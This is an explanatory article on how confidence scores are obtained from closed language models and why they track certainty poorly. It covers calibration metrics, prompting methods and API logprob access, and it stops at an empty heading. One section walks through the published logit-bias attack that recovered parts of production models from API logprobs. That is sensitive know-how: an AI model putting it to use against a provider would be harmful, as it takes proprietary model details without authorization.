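# Confidence scores from closed language models: how they are obtained and why they do not reliably measure certainty

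## Confidence, calibration and what "certainty" can mean

A confidence score for a language model is a number, usually from 0 to 1 or 0% to 100%, that estimates how likely one of the model's answers is to be right. Companies and researchers use these scores to decide which answers a person should check, which questions to send to a stronger model and when a system should decline to answer. With most commercial models, the simplest way to get a score is to ask the model to state one after its answer, such as "90% confident". Researchers disagree about how reliable these stated scores are, partly because "confidence" can refer to several quantities that may differ.

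### How a model produces an answer, and a number

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the unit is the token, a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model's neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

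$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and their logits after a question about the capital of Australia were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Programs usually store the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, which here are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so someone who sees only the probabilities cannot recover the logits.

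The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Before computing the probabilities, many systems divide the logits by a setting called the temperature, which, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, sharpens the distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above. With the same network and logits, "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.867 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.506 at a temperature of 2.

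Anyone can download the weights of an open model, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and read every logit and intermediate calculation. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through an app or a programming interface (API). The user sends text and gets text back, with some logprobs if the company chooses to return them.

When a model writes "90%", it produces those characters the same way it produced "Canberra", with logits, a softmax and a random draw. The procedure doesn't copy the number from the 0.665 probability computed a few steps earlier. The network may have learned to base the number on something relevant, since its later calculations can draw on its earlier ones, or it may have learned only that answers to such questions tend to come with numbers around 90. The text looks the same in either case, and a second run might well end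 in "85%".

### Four quantities that people call certainty

One confidence score is the probability of the answer's tokens. For a one-token answer, this is the softmax output. For longer answers, the token probabilities have to be combined. Multiplying them penalizes length, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean. Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. The result, token confidence, applies to a particular string of text and only indirectly to the claim it expresses. A model that writes "Canberra" half the time and "It is Canberra" the other half gives each string a probability of about 0.5, even though it always names the same city. Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer, so an answer has no single probability. When Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed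 only the preceding prompt, average token confidence rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

The share of repeated runs that give the same answer, often called self-consistency, can be computed from text alone, though ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. For a one-token answer sampled at temperature 1, this share approaches the token's probability as the number of runs grows. For longer answers, it counts different wordings of the same answer together, which token confidence does not do. A model can still be consistently wrong, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) shows with a tiny number of errors. The paper drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models, and every sample supported the wrong answer in four of one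 model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

Certainty can mean an internal signal that predicts whether an answer will be correct. To look for one, researchers record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and train a simple linear predictor, called a linear probe, to predict correctness from them. This requires an open model. The probe may also pick up little more than the topic of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes for a related task, predicting whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In nine of eleven combinations of model and factual dataset, the probe at the layer where the signal first appeared did no better than a predictor that used only the words of the question.

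The confidence a model states, which papers call **verbalized confidence**, is the easiest score to get and the hardest to interpret, for the reason given above. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token confidence, measured as the average logprob of the answer's tokens, explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated in the same run. This result rules out the stated number being a simple readout of the token probabilities, but leaves open whether it draws on something else inside the network.

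In practice these quantities correlate poorly. Across the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, raw stated confidence had almost no rank correlation with the probes' output (0.086). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for one closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 hard science questions. P(True) is a hybrid score in which the model judges its own answer and the score is the probability of the token "True". Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Yet stated confidence did best on a measure of how many errors remain when a user keeps only the most confident answers. Fifty questions are too few to establish any of these differences, but the change in ranking raises the question of what a confidence score should be judged on.

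### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right: 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that calibrated scores do not necessarily discriminate. In their example, a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help identify the errors.

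The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For discrimination the common choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

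$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Model B gives 99% to every right answer and 91% to every wrong one.

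| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.174 |
| ECE, B's two values in separate bins | 0 | 0.190 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.166 |

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. With ten bins, all of B's answers fall in the 0.9 to 1 bin. Their mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.974 and their accuracy is 0.80, so B's ECE is 0.174. AUROC compares the confidence scores in each of the 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. B's score is higher for the right answer in every pair, which gives an AUROC of 1, while A's scores are always tied, which gives 0.5. A's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160, and B's is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.91² ≈ 0.166.

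A scores better than B on ECE and slightly better on the Brier score, but most users would be better off with B. A user who noticed the pattern in some graded answers could set a cutoff at 95%, which would keep all 80 right answers and none of the wrong ones. The user could also relabel 99% as 100% and 91% as 0%, which would bring B's Brier score down to zero. No cutoff or relabeling would improve A's results.

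Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the bins fall. With fifteen equal bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates B's two values. The gaps are then 0.01 for the 80 right answers and 0.91 for the 20 wrong ones, and the ECE rises to 0.190 although no score has changed. Binning also affects results on real data. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.034 for their probes with ten bins, but 0.037 and 0.050 with fifteen. Studies also differ in how they set the bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins plus an eleventh for answers given a confidence of exactly 1.

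A real case close to Model A turns up in those 842 questions. The three signals, after recalibration, had to predict answers of which only 28% were right. Stated confidence had half the ECE of agreement among ten samples (0.033 against 0.068), and it got there largely by staying near the average success rate. To see what this cost, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts, following a method from weather forecasting:

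$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how far the success rates of answers with different scores spread around the average, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. In the invented example, A has a resolution of 0 and B has 0.160, the maximum possible when 80% of answers are right. In the real data, agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had the better ECE, so a reader who looked only at ECE would have picked the less useful signal.

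How much discrimination is enough depends on the use. Yona and colleagues put the typical AUROC in published work on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that cutting its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Meyer and colleagues report higher AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, but each model made only eight or nine errors on 100 trivia questions, so they are weak evidence about harder material.

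### Proper scoring rules, and what training rewards

The Brier score, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. If that probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the penalty is lowest at $p = q$. If the penalty used absolute rather than squared error, a forecaster who is 80% sure would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%, and so would do better by overstating its confidence. ECE fails in a different way, since a forecaster can reduce it to zero by always reporting the average success rate.

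ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, chose the Brier score for their benchmark on the ground that it "incentivises truthful probability reporting". That is right for a forecaster who is trying to do well by the rule. A language model has such an incentive only if its training or its instructions tie its output to the score. Applied afterwards to finished answers, the rule measures the numbers and does nothing to make them sincere. And because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, a low one does not show by itself that a model is well calibrated.

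In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained on enormous amounts of text, and its penalty at each step is the negative logprob it gave to the token that came next. This logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the next-token probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. Those frequencies reflect how often a wording appears, so a popular mistake can get a high probability.

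Developers then carry out post-training, which the textbook divides into three stages: instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses; preference alignment, which raises the probability of responses that people or other models preferred; and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The last two stages reward preferred or correct responses without requiring the model's probabilities to match any frequency. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training degrades the well-calibrated signals of pretrained models and makes the models more overconfident. Users of a closed model normally have access only to the post-trained version.

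The reinforcement learning stage also produces reasoning models, which write out their working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. This changes what token confidence can mean. If the working ends with "so the total is 48", the token "48" in the final answer will usually have a probability near 1, even if the steps that led there were unreliable. Agreement between separate runs can still reveal that unreliability, because each run writes new working.

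### Predicting correctness and reporting a state

The metrics above compare confidence scores with an answer key, so a score can do well on them without measuring anything inside the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two open models. Llama3-70B, trained to predict from an exam question alone whether it would answer correctly, reached an accuracy of 77.6%. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model trained to make the same predictions about Llama, reached 78.2%. Qwen has no access to Llama's activations, so it can only have learned which kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly. When a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy, the model may therefore be doing something that an outsider with a record of past results could do equally well.

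*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this finding. The three open models in the study were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model would succeed also predicted another's success. On factual questions where one model was right and another wrong, probes on a model's own activations outperformed probes on the other models' activations by about 5%. They had no advantage in mathematics. Some private information therefore seems to exist, at least in models of seven to nine billion parameters, but it is modest and limited to certain subjects. Whether a model's written confidence uses this information is a separate question.

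The reverse case is a score that reports a state correctly and fails to predict correctness. A model that answers "Sydney" in ten runs out of ten and writes "98% sure" is giving a fair account of how settled its answer is. The answer is still wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that a model's words should match its intrinsic uncertainty, by which they mean its tendency to give conflicting answers when asked again. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for this match, known as faithful calibration. For a response with $L$ assertions $s_1, \ldots, s_L$,

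$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

where dec is how decisive the wording sounds to a reader and conf is the model's intrinsic confidence, both from 0 to 1. Two flat assertions (dec = 1) with intrinsic confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 give $F = 1 - (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$. Whether either assertion is true appears nowhere in the formula.

The two goals can conflict. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that two techniques designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy, when tried on four models, drastically reduced the match between the models' wording and their intrinsic confidence. A simpler rescaling method did not. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most research has pursued only the match with accuracy.

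The phrase "the model's state" is also ambiguous. Yona and colleagues define it by the model's behavior, using its repeated answers, while other researchers use token probabilities or activations. A stated 70% could match one of these and not the others, so a claim that a score reflects the model's state is incomplete without a definition of that state.

Evidence about confidence scores from closed models has to address both whether the scores predict correct answers and whether they reflect a state of the model. Outsiders can test the first, for both the level of the scores and their ranking of answers, using only questions whose answers they know. To test the second, they need a separate measurement of the model's state, and with a closed model the only candidates are repeated runs and whatever logprobs the company returns.

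## How researchers get a confidence score out of a closed model

To get a stated confidence from a closed model, a researcher sends it a question, asks how likely its answer is to be right, and uses a program to extract the number from the reply. Researchers phrase this request in several ways, and the wording can change the score the same model gives. In the earliest work, researchers relied less on phrasing because they trained the model to state probabilities.

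### From training to prompting

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans reported what they believed was the first language model to state calibrated probabilities for its own answers in ordinary language. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model that OpenAI offered through its API, which means they trained it further on their own examples. Each example contained an arithmetic question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence level. Given "What is 952 – 55?" and the answer "897", the trained model might add "61%".

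The confidence levels in the examples came from GPT-3's success rate on each type of question. If it got 61% of a certain kind of subtraction right, every example of that kind was labeled 61%, including the ones with wrong answers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this produces some bad labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. In a second version, they replaced the percentages with five words, each covering a fifth of the scale, and converted each word to the midpoint of its interval, so "medium" counted as 0.5.

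After training on addition and subtraction, the model stated a percentage confidence in its answers to other kinds of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, these percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the answers' token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess carried over from the training questions. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities scored best at 0.104, while the stated percentages (0.155) did no better than the constant guess (0.153).

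Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can express in words everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting it. They note that a model could be calibrated without being honest, by imitating a calibrated person, but they thought this unlikely if calibration carried over to diverse new questions. They also found signs that GPT-3 drew on internal representations that correlate with uncertainty. Still, the labels taught GPT-3 which types of question it tends to get wrong, and Xiao and colleagues later showed that an unrelated model can learn this from a record of results.

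A year later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) dispensed with the training. It divides the task into prompting (how to ask), sampling (how to get several responses) and aggregation (how to combine them). For sampling, a researcher can repeat the prompt, reword the question or add a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...", on the theory that an unsure model will give way more easily. The simplest way to aggregate is to take the share of responses that agree. A second method, Avg-Conf, weights each response $\hat{Y}_i$ by its stated confidence $C_i$:

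$$C(Y) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{Y}_i = Y]\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Suppose four responses answer 3 with 90% confidence each, and a fifth answers 4 with 40%. Agreement is 0.80 and Avg-Conf is 3.6/4.0 = 0.90. However, if all five responses agree, Avg-Conf is 1 even if the model wrote "30%" every time.

Xiong and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and found that the stated scores fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. The scores improved with more capable models, but even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.627 over eight datasets. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) report that scores still bunch in six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three values accounting for 78% to 92% of replies.

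### Forms of the request

| Procedure | Prompt, in paraphrase | What it assumes about the model |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Answer the question and give your confidence from 0 to 100. | It can assess an answer it has only just produced. |
| Second turn | How likely is the answer you gave to be correct? | It can review a finished answer without favoring it. |
| Several candidates | Give your four best guesses and the probability of each. | It can find serious alternatives and weigh them. |
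| Every option | Give a probability for each of A, B, C and D. | It can divide its confidence over a complete set. |
| Verbal class | Pick the phrase that fits, from "no chance" to "almost certain". | It uses the phrases as the researcher's conversion does. |
| True or false | Is this proposed answer true or false? | It can recognize a right answer when it sees one. |
| Range | Give a range that has a 90% chance of containing the number. | It has information about how far off its estimate may be. |

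Researchers who ask for the score in a second turn have to decide how to present the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate API call that refers to "your answer". Xiong and colleagues also tried opening a new chat session and showing the model a "possible answer", because people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the two approaches directly by presenting an answer as either the model's own or the user's. If the score depended only on the answer's quality, it would be the same in both cases.

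*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely reused prompt that asks the model for several guesses and the probability that each is correct. The guess with the highest probability becomes the answer, and its probability becomes the score. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which considering alternatives made people less overconfident.

When a model expresses confidence in words, researchers have to convert the words to numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases with their numerical ranges, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "likely" and 0.9 to 1 for "almost certain". Tian and colleagues instead took each phrase's value from a survey of 123 people, or from the model's own accuracy when it used that phrase on separate questions. With the accuracy method, the model only sorts its answers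 into groups, and the researcher calculates each group's value using an answer key. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the model uses "likely" as people do.

When the model judges whether an answer is true or false, researchers can use the probability of "True" as the score if the API returns it. Otherwise they can repeat the question and use the share of "True" verdicts, as Tian and colleagues did with ten samples. Ten samples allow only eleven different scores, and those scores are noisy. If the model answers "True" 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 10} \approx 0.13$.

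When the answer is a quantity, the researcher sets a confidence level, such as 90%, and asks the model for a range that should contain the true value that often. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small closed models to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$), giving a lower and an upper power of ten. The models' 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at a requested level of 90% and 64% at 99%, so the requested level had almost no effect on how often the ranges were correct.

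A model could reach any target by giving very wide ranges, so Epstein and colleagues used a score that also penalizes width, where lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true answer. In powers of ten, a range from 12 to 14 scores 2 if the true answer is 13 and 2 + 20 × 2 = 42 if it is 16. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked eleven newer models for 90% ranges on forecasting questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true answer. Because the two studies used different questions, their figures do not show how much models have improved.

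### Choices that affect the score

A prompt usually explains some points on the confidence scale, and the explanations differ. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes 70 as "moderately confident". ffrench-Constant and colleagues define 50 as a coin flip and 25 as guessing among four options. In their test, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and the prompt itself may have suggested 25. The researchers acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt.

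The precision a prompt asks for also affects the scores. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, noticed that models mostly used multiples of 0.1 from 0.0 to 1.0 unless the prompt was more specific. This makes it hard to set a cutoff, because many answers share a score. Asking Claude 3 for two decimals spread the scores out but changed the model's answer in two cases.

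**Order of reasoning and rating.** Some researchers prompt the model for only a number, and others for an analysis first. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) includes both versions. Xiong and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 28% to 80.3% and reduced ECE from 0.66 to 0.10. With this kind of prompt, the confidence scores across their datasets stayed between 80% and 100%, so most of the improvement in ECE came from better answers. AUROC on the math problems worsened, from 0.65 to 0.55.

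With another of their prompts, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and these are multiplied to get the overall score. Two steps at 95% give about 90%, but ten steps at 95% give about 60%, so a model that splits the same solution into more steps will tend to get a lower score. Multiplying also assumes that each number is the chance that a step is right if the earlier steps were right, and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

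**Refusals and unreadable replies.** Wang and colleagues reran prompts that had produced a refusal or a reply their program could not read, and dropped the cases that still failed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead replace such replies with a random answer at 25% confidence because, they argue, dropping them would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better. The expected Brier score of such an entry is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. If a model answers 80 easy questions with a Brier score of 0.05 and refuses 20 hard ones, dropping the refusals leaves its score at 0.05, while counting them raises it to 0.0775.

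Under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst model in the test with a Brier score of 0.367, would have done better by refusing every question. The 25% also doesn't measure how sure a model was, because most refusals came on questions asking for a particular word from a well-known text, where the model usually declined to reproduce copyrighted material. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unreadable reply 18.7% of the time, often enough for the rule to affect its result noticeably.

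**A model's stated probabilities may not add up to 1.** Wang and colleagues asked models for a probability for every label in three classification tasks. Two Claude models gave probabilities that added up to 1 in more than 95% of replies when there were two or six labels. Mixtral's did so in about 75% of replies with two labels and 58% with sixty. The usual fix is to divide each probability by the total. If a model gives four options 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 1.3, so the leading option drops from 0.70 to 0.54.

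Wang and colleagues reach the same result by using the logarithm of each stated probability in place of the missing logit and then applying softmax. This also lets them recalibrate the scores with a temperature. They warn against applying softmax directly to the stated probabilities because this flattens them. With sixty labels, an option the model gave a probability of 1 would drop to $e/(59+e)$, or about 0.04.

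### One question through three procedures

Xiong and colleagues print one complete example of their basic prompt. The model is asked how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. The model's output was "3, 85%", and 3 is correct. The scores below for the other two procedures are invented but follow the rules described above.

If asked for three guesses, the model might assign probabilities of 80% to 3, 25% to 4 and 15% to 2.5. These add up to 120%, but the total can't exceed 100% because at most one of the answers can be right. A researcher could record the confidence in the first answer as 80%, or divide it by the total and record 67%. If asked to choose a phrase that describes its confidence, the model might choose "almost certain", which the researcher would convert to 95%, the midpoint of the range assigned to that phrase.

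The answer is 3 each time, but the score is 85%, 80%, 67% or 95%, depending on the method. If a company sends every answer scored below 75% to a human reviewer, only the 67% version goes to review, and it differs from the 80% version only in the researcher's arithmetic. Measured differences can also be large. On one set of science questions, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.065 with four guesses, 0.234 with one guess and a number in the same reply, and 0.340 when the number came in a second turn.

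### Prompts that steer the model or describe its record

More recent methods keep the request for a number but change what surrounds it. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious one tells the model to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". They then multiply the mean of the five confidence scores, $\mu$, by the share of replies that give the most common answer, $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$, and by a measure of how little the scores moved:

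$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five scores. Suppose the robe question gets 50%, 70%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and four of the five replies give the answer 3. The mean is 0.78, the standard deviation is 0.163 and the last factor is 0.827, so the final score is 0.78 × 0.8 × 0.827 = 0.52. The neutral prompt alone would have given 85%.

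The instructions are meant to shift the model's scores, so the method does not treat any single score as a faithful measure of certainty. It assumes that the scores will change less when the model is more certain of its answer. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, and in the best case it cut ECE by 39.8%. Part of such a gain comes from the formula, which multiplies the mean score by two factors that cannot exceed 1, so the result is never higher than the mean. This helps calibrate an overconfident model but could worsen the calibration of an underconfident one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of their question categories.

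In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the model a record of its past calibration. The model first plays a 50-round game of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence each time and receiving points under a proper scoring rule. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The researchers put the full record, with running totals and labels such as "overconfident", before each new question and add an instruction to think step by step. The model's weights do not change, so any effect has to come from the prompt.

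REHEARSE assumes that a model's errors in confidence are similar across subjects and that the model can correct for them after reading about them. It also needs an answer key for the game, though not for the subject of the later questions. The full method lowered average ECE over four models from 0.311 to 0.130. The step-by-step instruction alone accounted for most of that drop, lowering ECE to 0.166 while raising accuracy from 63.5% to 77.8%. The game record alone lowered ECE to 0.279. For o3-mini, the only closed model in the study, the full method reduced ECE from 0.101 to 0.087, but AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684, so the scores became slightly better calibrated but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

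## What closed APIs reveal about token probabilities

Most procedures described so far need only text, so researchers can use them with any closed model. Token confidence also requires the logprobs of the answer's tokens, which companies return for some models but not others. OpenAI returns none for GPT-6 Astra, and a developer reports the same for Google's recent Gemini models.

### Current rules

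Whether an OpenAI model provides logprobs can depend on its reasoning effort setting, which controls how much hidden reasoning the model writes before it replies. At the lowest level, `none`, it writes no hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for logprobs only at `none` and return an error at any other level. Both models default to `none`, so developers can request logprobs without changing the setting. The older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error for logprobs requests at every level.

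OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has almost the same rule, requiring developers to remove the logprob parameters from any request whose effort is not `none`. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support `none`, so developers have no permitted way to get logprobs from them. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do support it, which implies that they can return logprobs, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. A developer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore loses the option to request logprobs.

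OpenAI's documentation is less clear about two other generations. GPT-5.6 supports `none`, but *Using GPT-5.6* has no rule on logprobs. The GPT-6 guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which reached the API in November, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

The evidence for Google comes from a forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The user J_Kvt reported that neither of those models returned logprobs through either of Google's two APIs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said this was working as intended and that Google no longer returns logprobs for 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it fits what J_Kvt observed.

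Anthropic's API for its Claude models had no parameter for requesting logprobs as of 2025.

| Models | Logprobs available? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Yes | OpenAI's code examples |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only at effort `none` | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only at effort `none` (implied) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |
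| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | J_Kvt, forum report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | J_Kvt, forum report and reply |
| Claude models | No, as of 2025 | Anthropic's API parameters |

### How access changed

In 2022, Lin and colleagues could compare GPT-3's stated percentages with its token probabilities because OpenAI made both available. OpenAI's later interface for chat models, Chat Completions, did not offer logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities) at first. OpenAI added them on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog*. Users could then see up to five alternatives for each token (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023). The limit is now 20, according to the interface's reference page, *Create chat completion*.

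In 2024, security researchers showed that logprobs could reveal facts about a model's design. A model computes its logits by multiplying a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The network's width, $d$, may be only a few thousand, while the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every set of logits is a combination of the same $d$ columns of the output matrix. Someone who collects complete sets of logits for more than $d$ prompts can work out $d$ by counting how many of the sets are linearly independent.

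The API returned only the top few logprobs, but it also let users add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker could use a large bias $b$ to push token $i$ into the visible list, next to a reference token $r$. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit to produce the logprobs $\ell$, so the original difference is easy to recover:

$$z_i - z_r = \ell_i - \ell_r - b$$

In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a logit of 2 and "Melbourne" had 0. With a bias of 10 on "Melbourne", their logprobs would be about −8.0005 and −0.0005. The logprob of "Melbourne" is 8 higher, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, the original difference between their logits. Repeating this for every token recovers all the logits, except for an unknown constant that is the same for each.

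In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used attacks of this kind to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

Access to logprobs became more restricted with reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that no reasoning model had offered logprobs since then. The user who started the thread had relied on logprobs to judge answers and had to remove them after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The later rule for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 restored some access, but only with reasoning turned off.

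OpenAI's guides give no reason for the restriction. OpenAI may have wanted to protect the design of its models after the 2024 attacks, or to make it harder for competitors to train their own models on the outputs. But the same rule removes `temperature` and `top_p`, two settings that control random sampling, so OpenAI may have been limiting technical controls in general. The alternatives it suggests for developers who lose these parameters control the depth of reasoning and the length of the reply, and none provides a probability. The reply about Gemini gives no reason either.

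OpenAI is also retiring some of the older models that do return logprobs. It lists October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lists no date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Researchers who want token probabilities from an OpenAI model may therefore have to study one that is several generations old, and their results may not apply to current models.

### What a returned logprob measures

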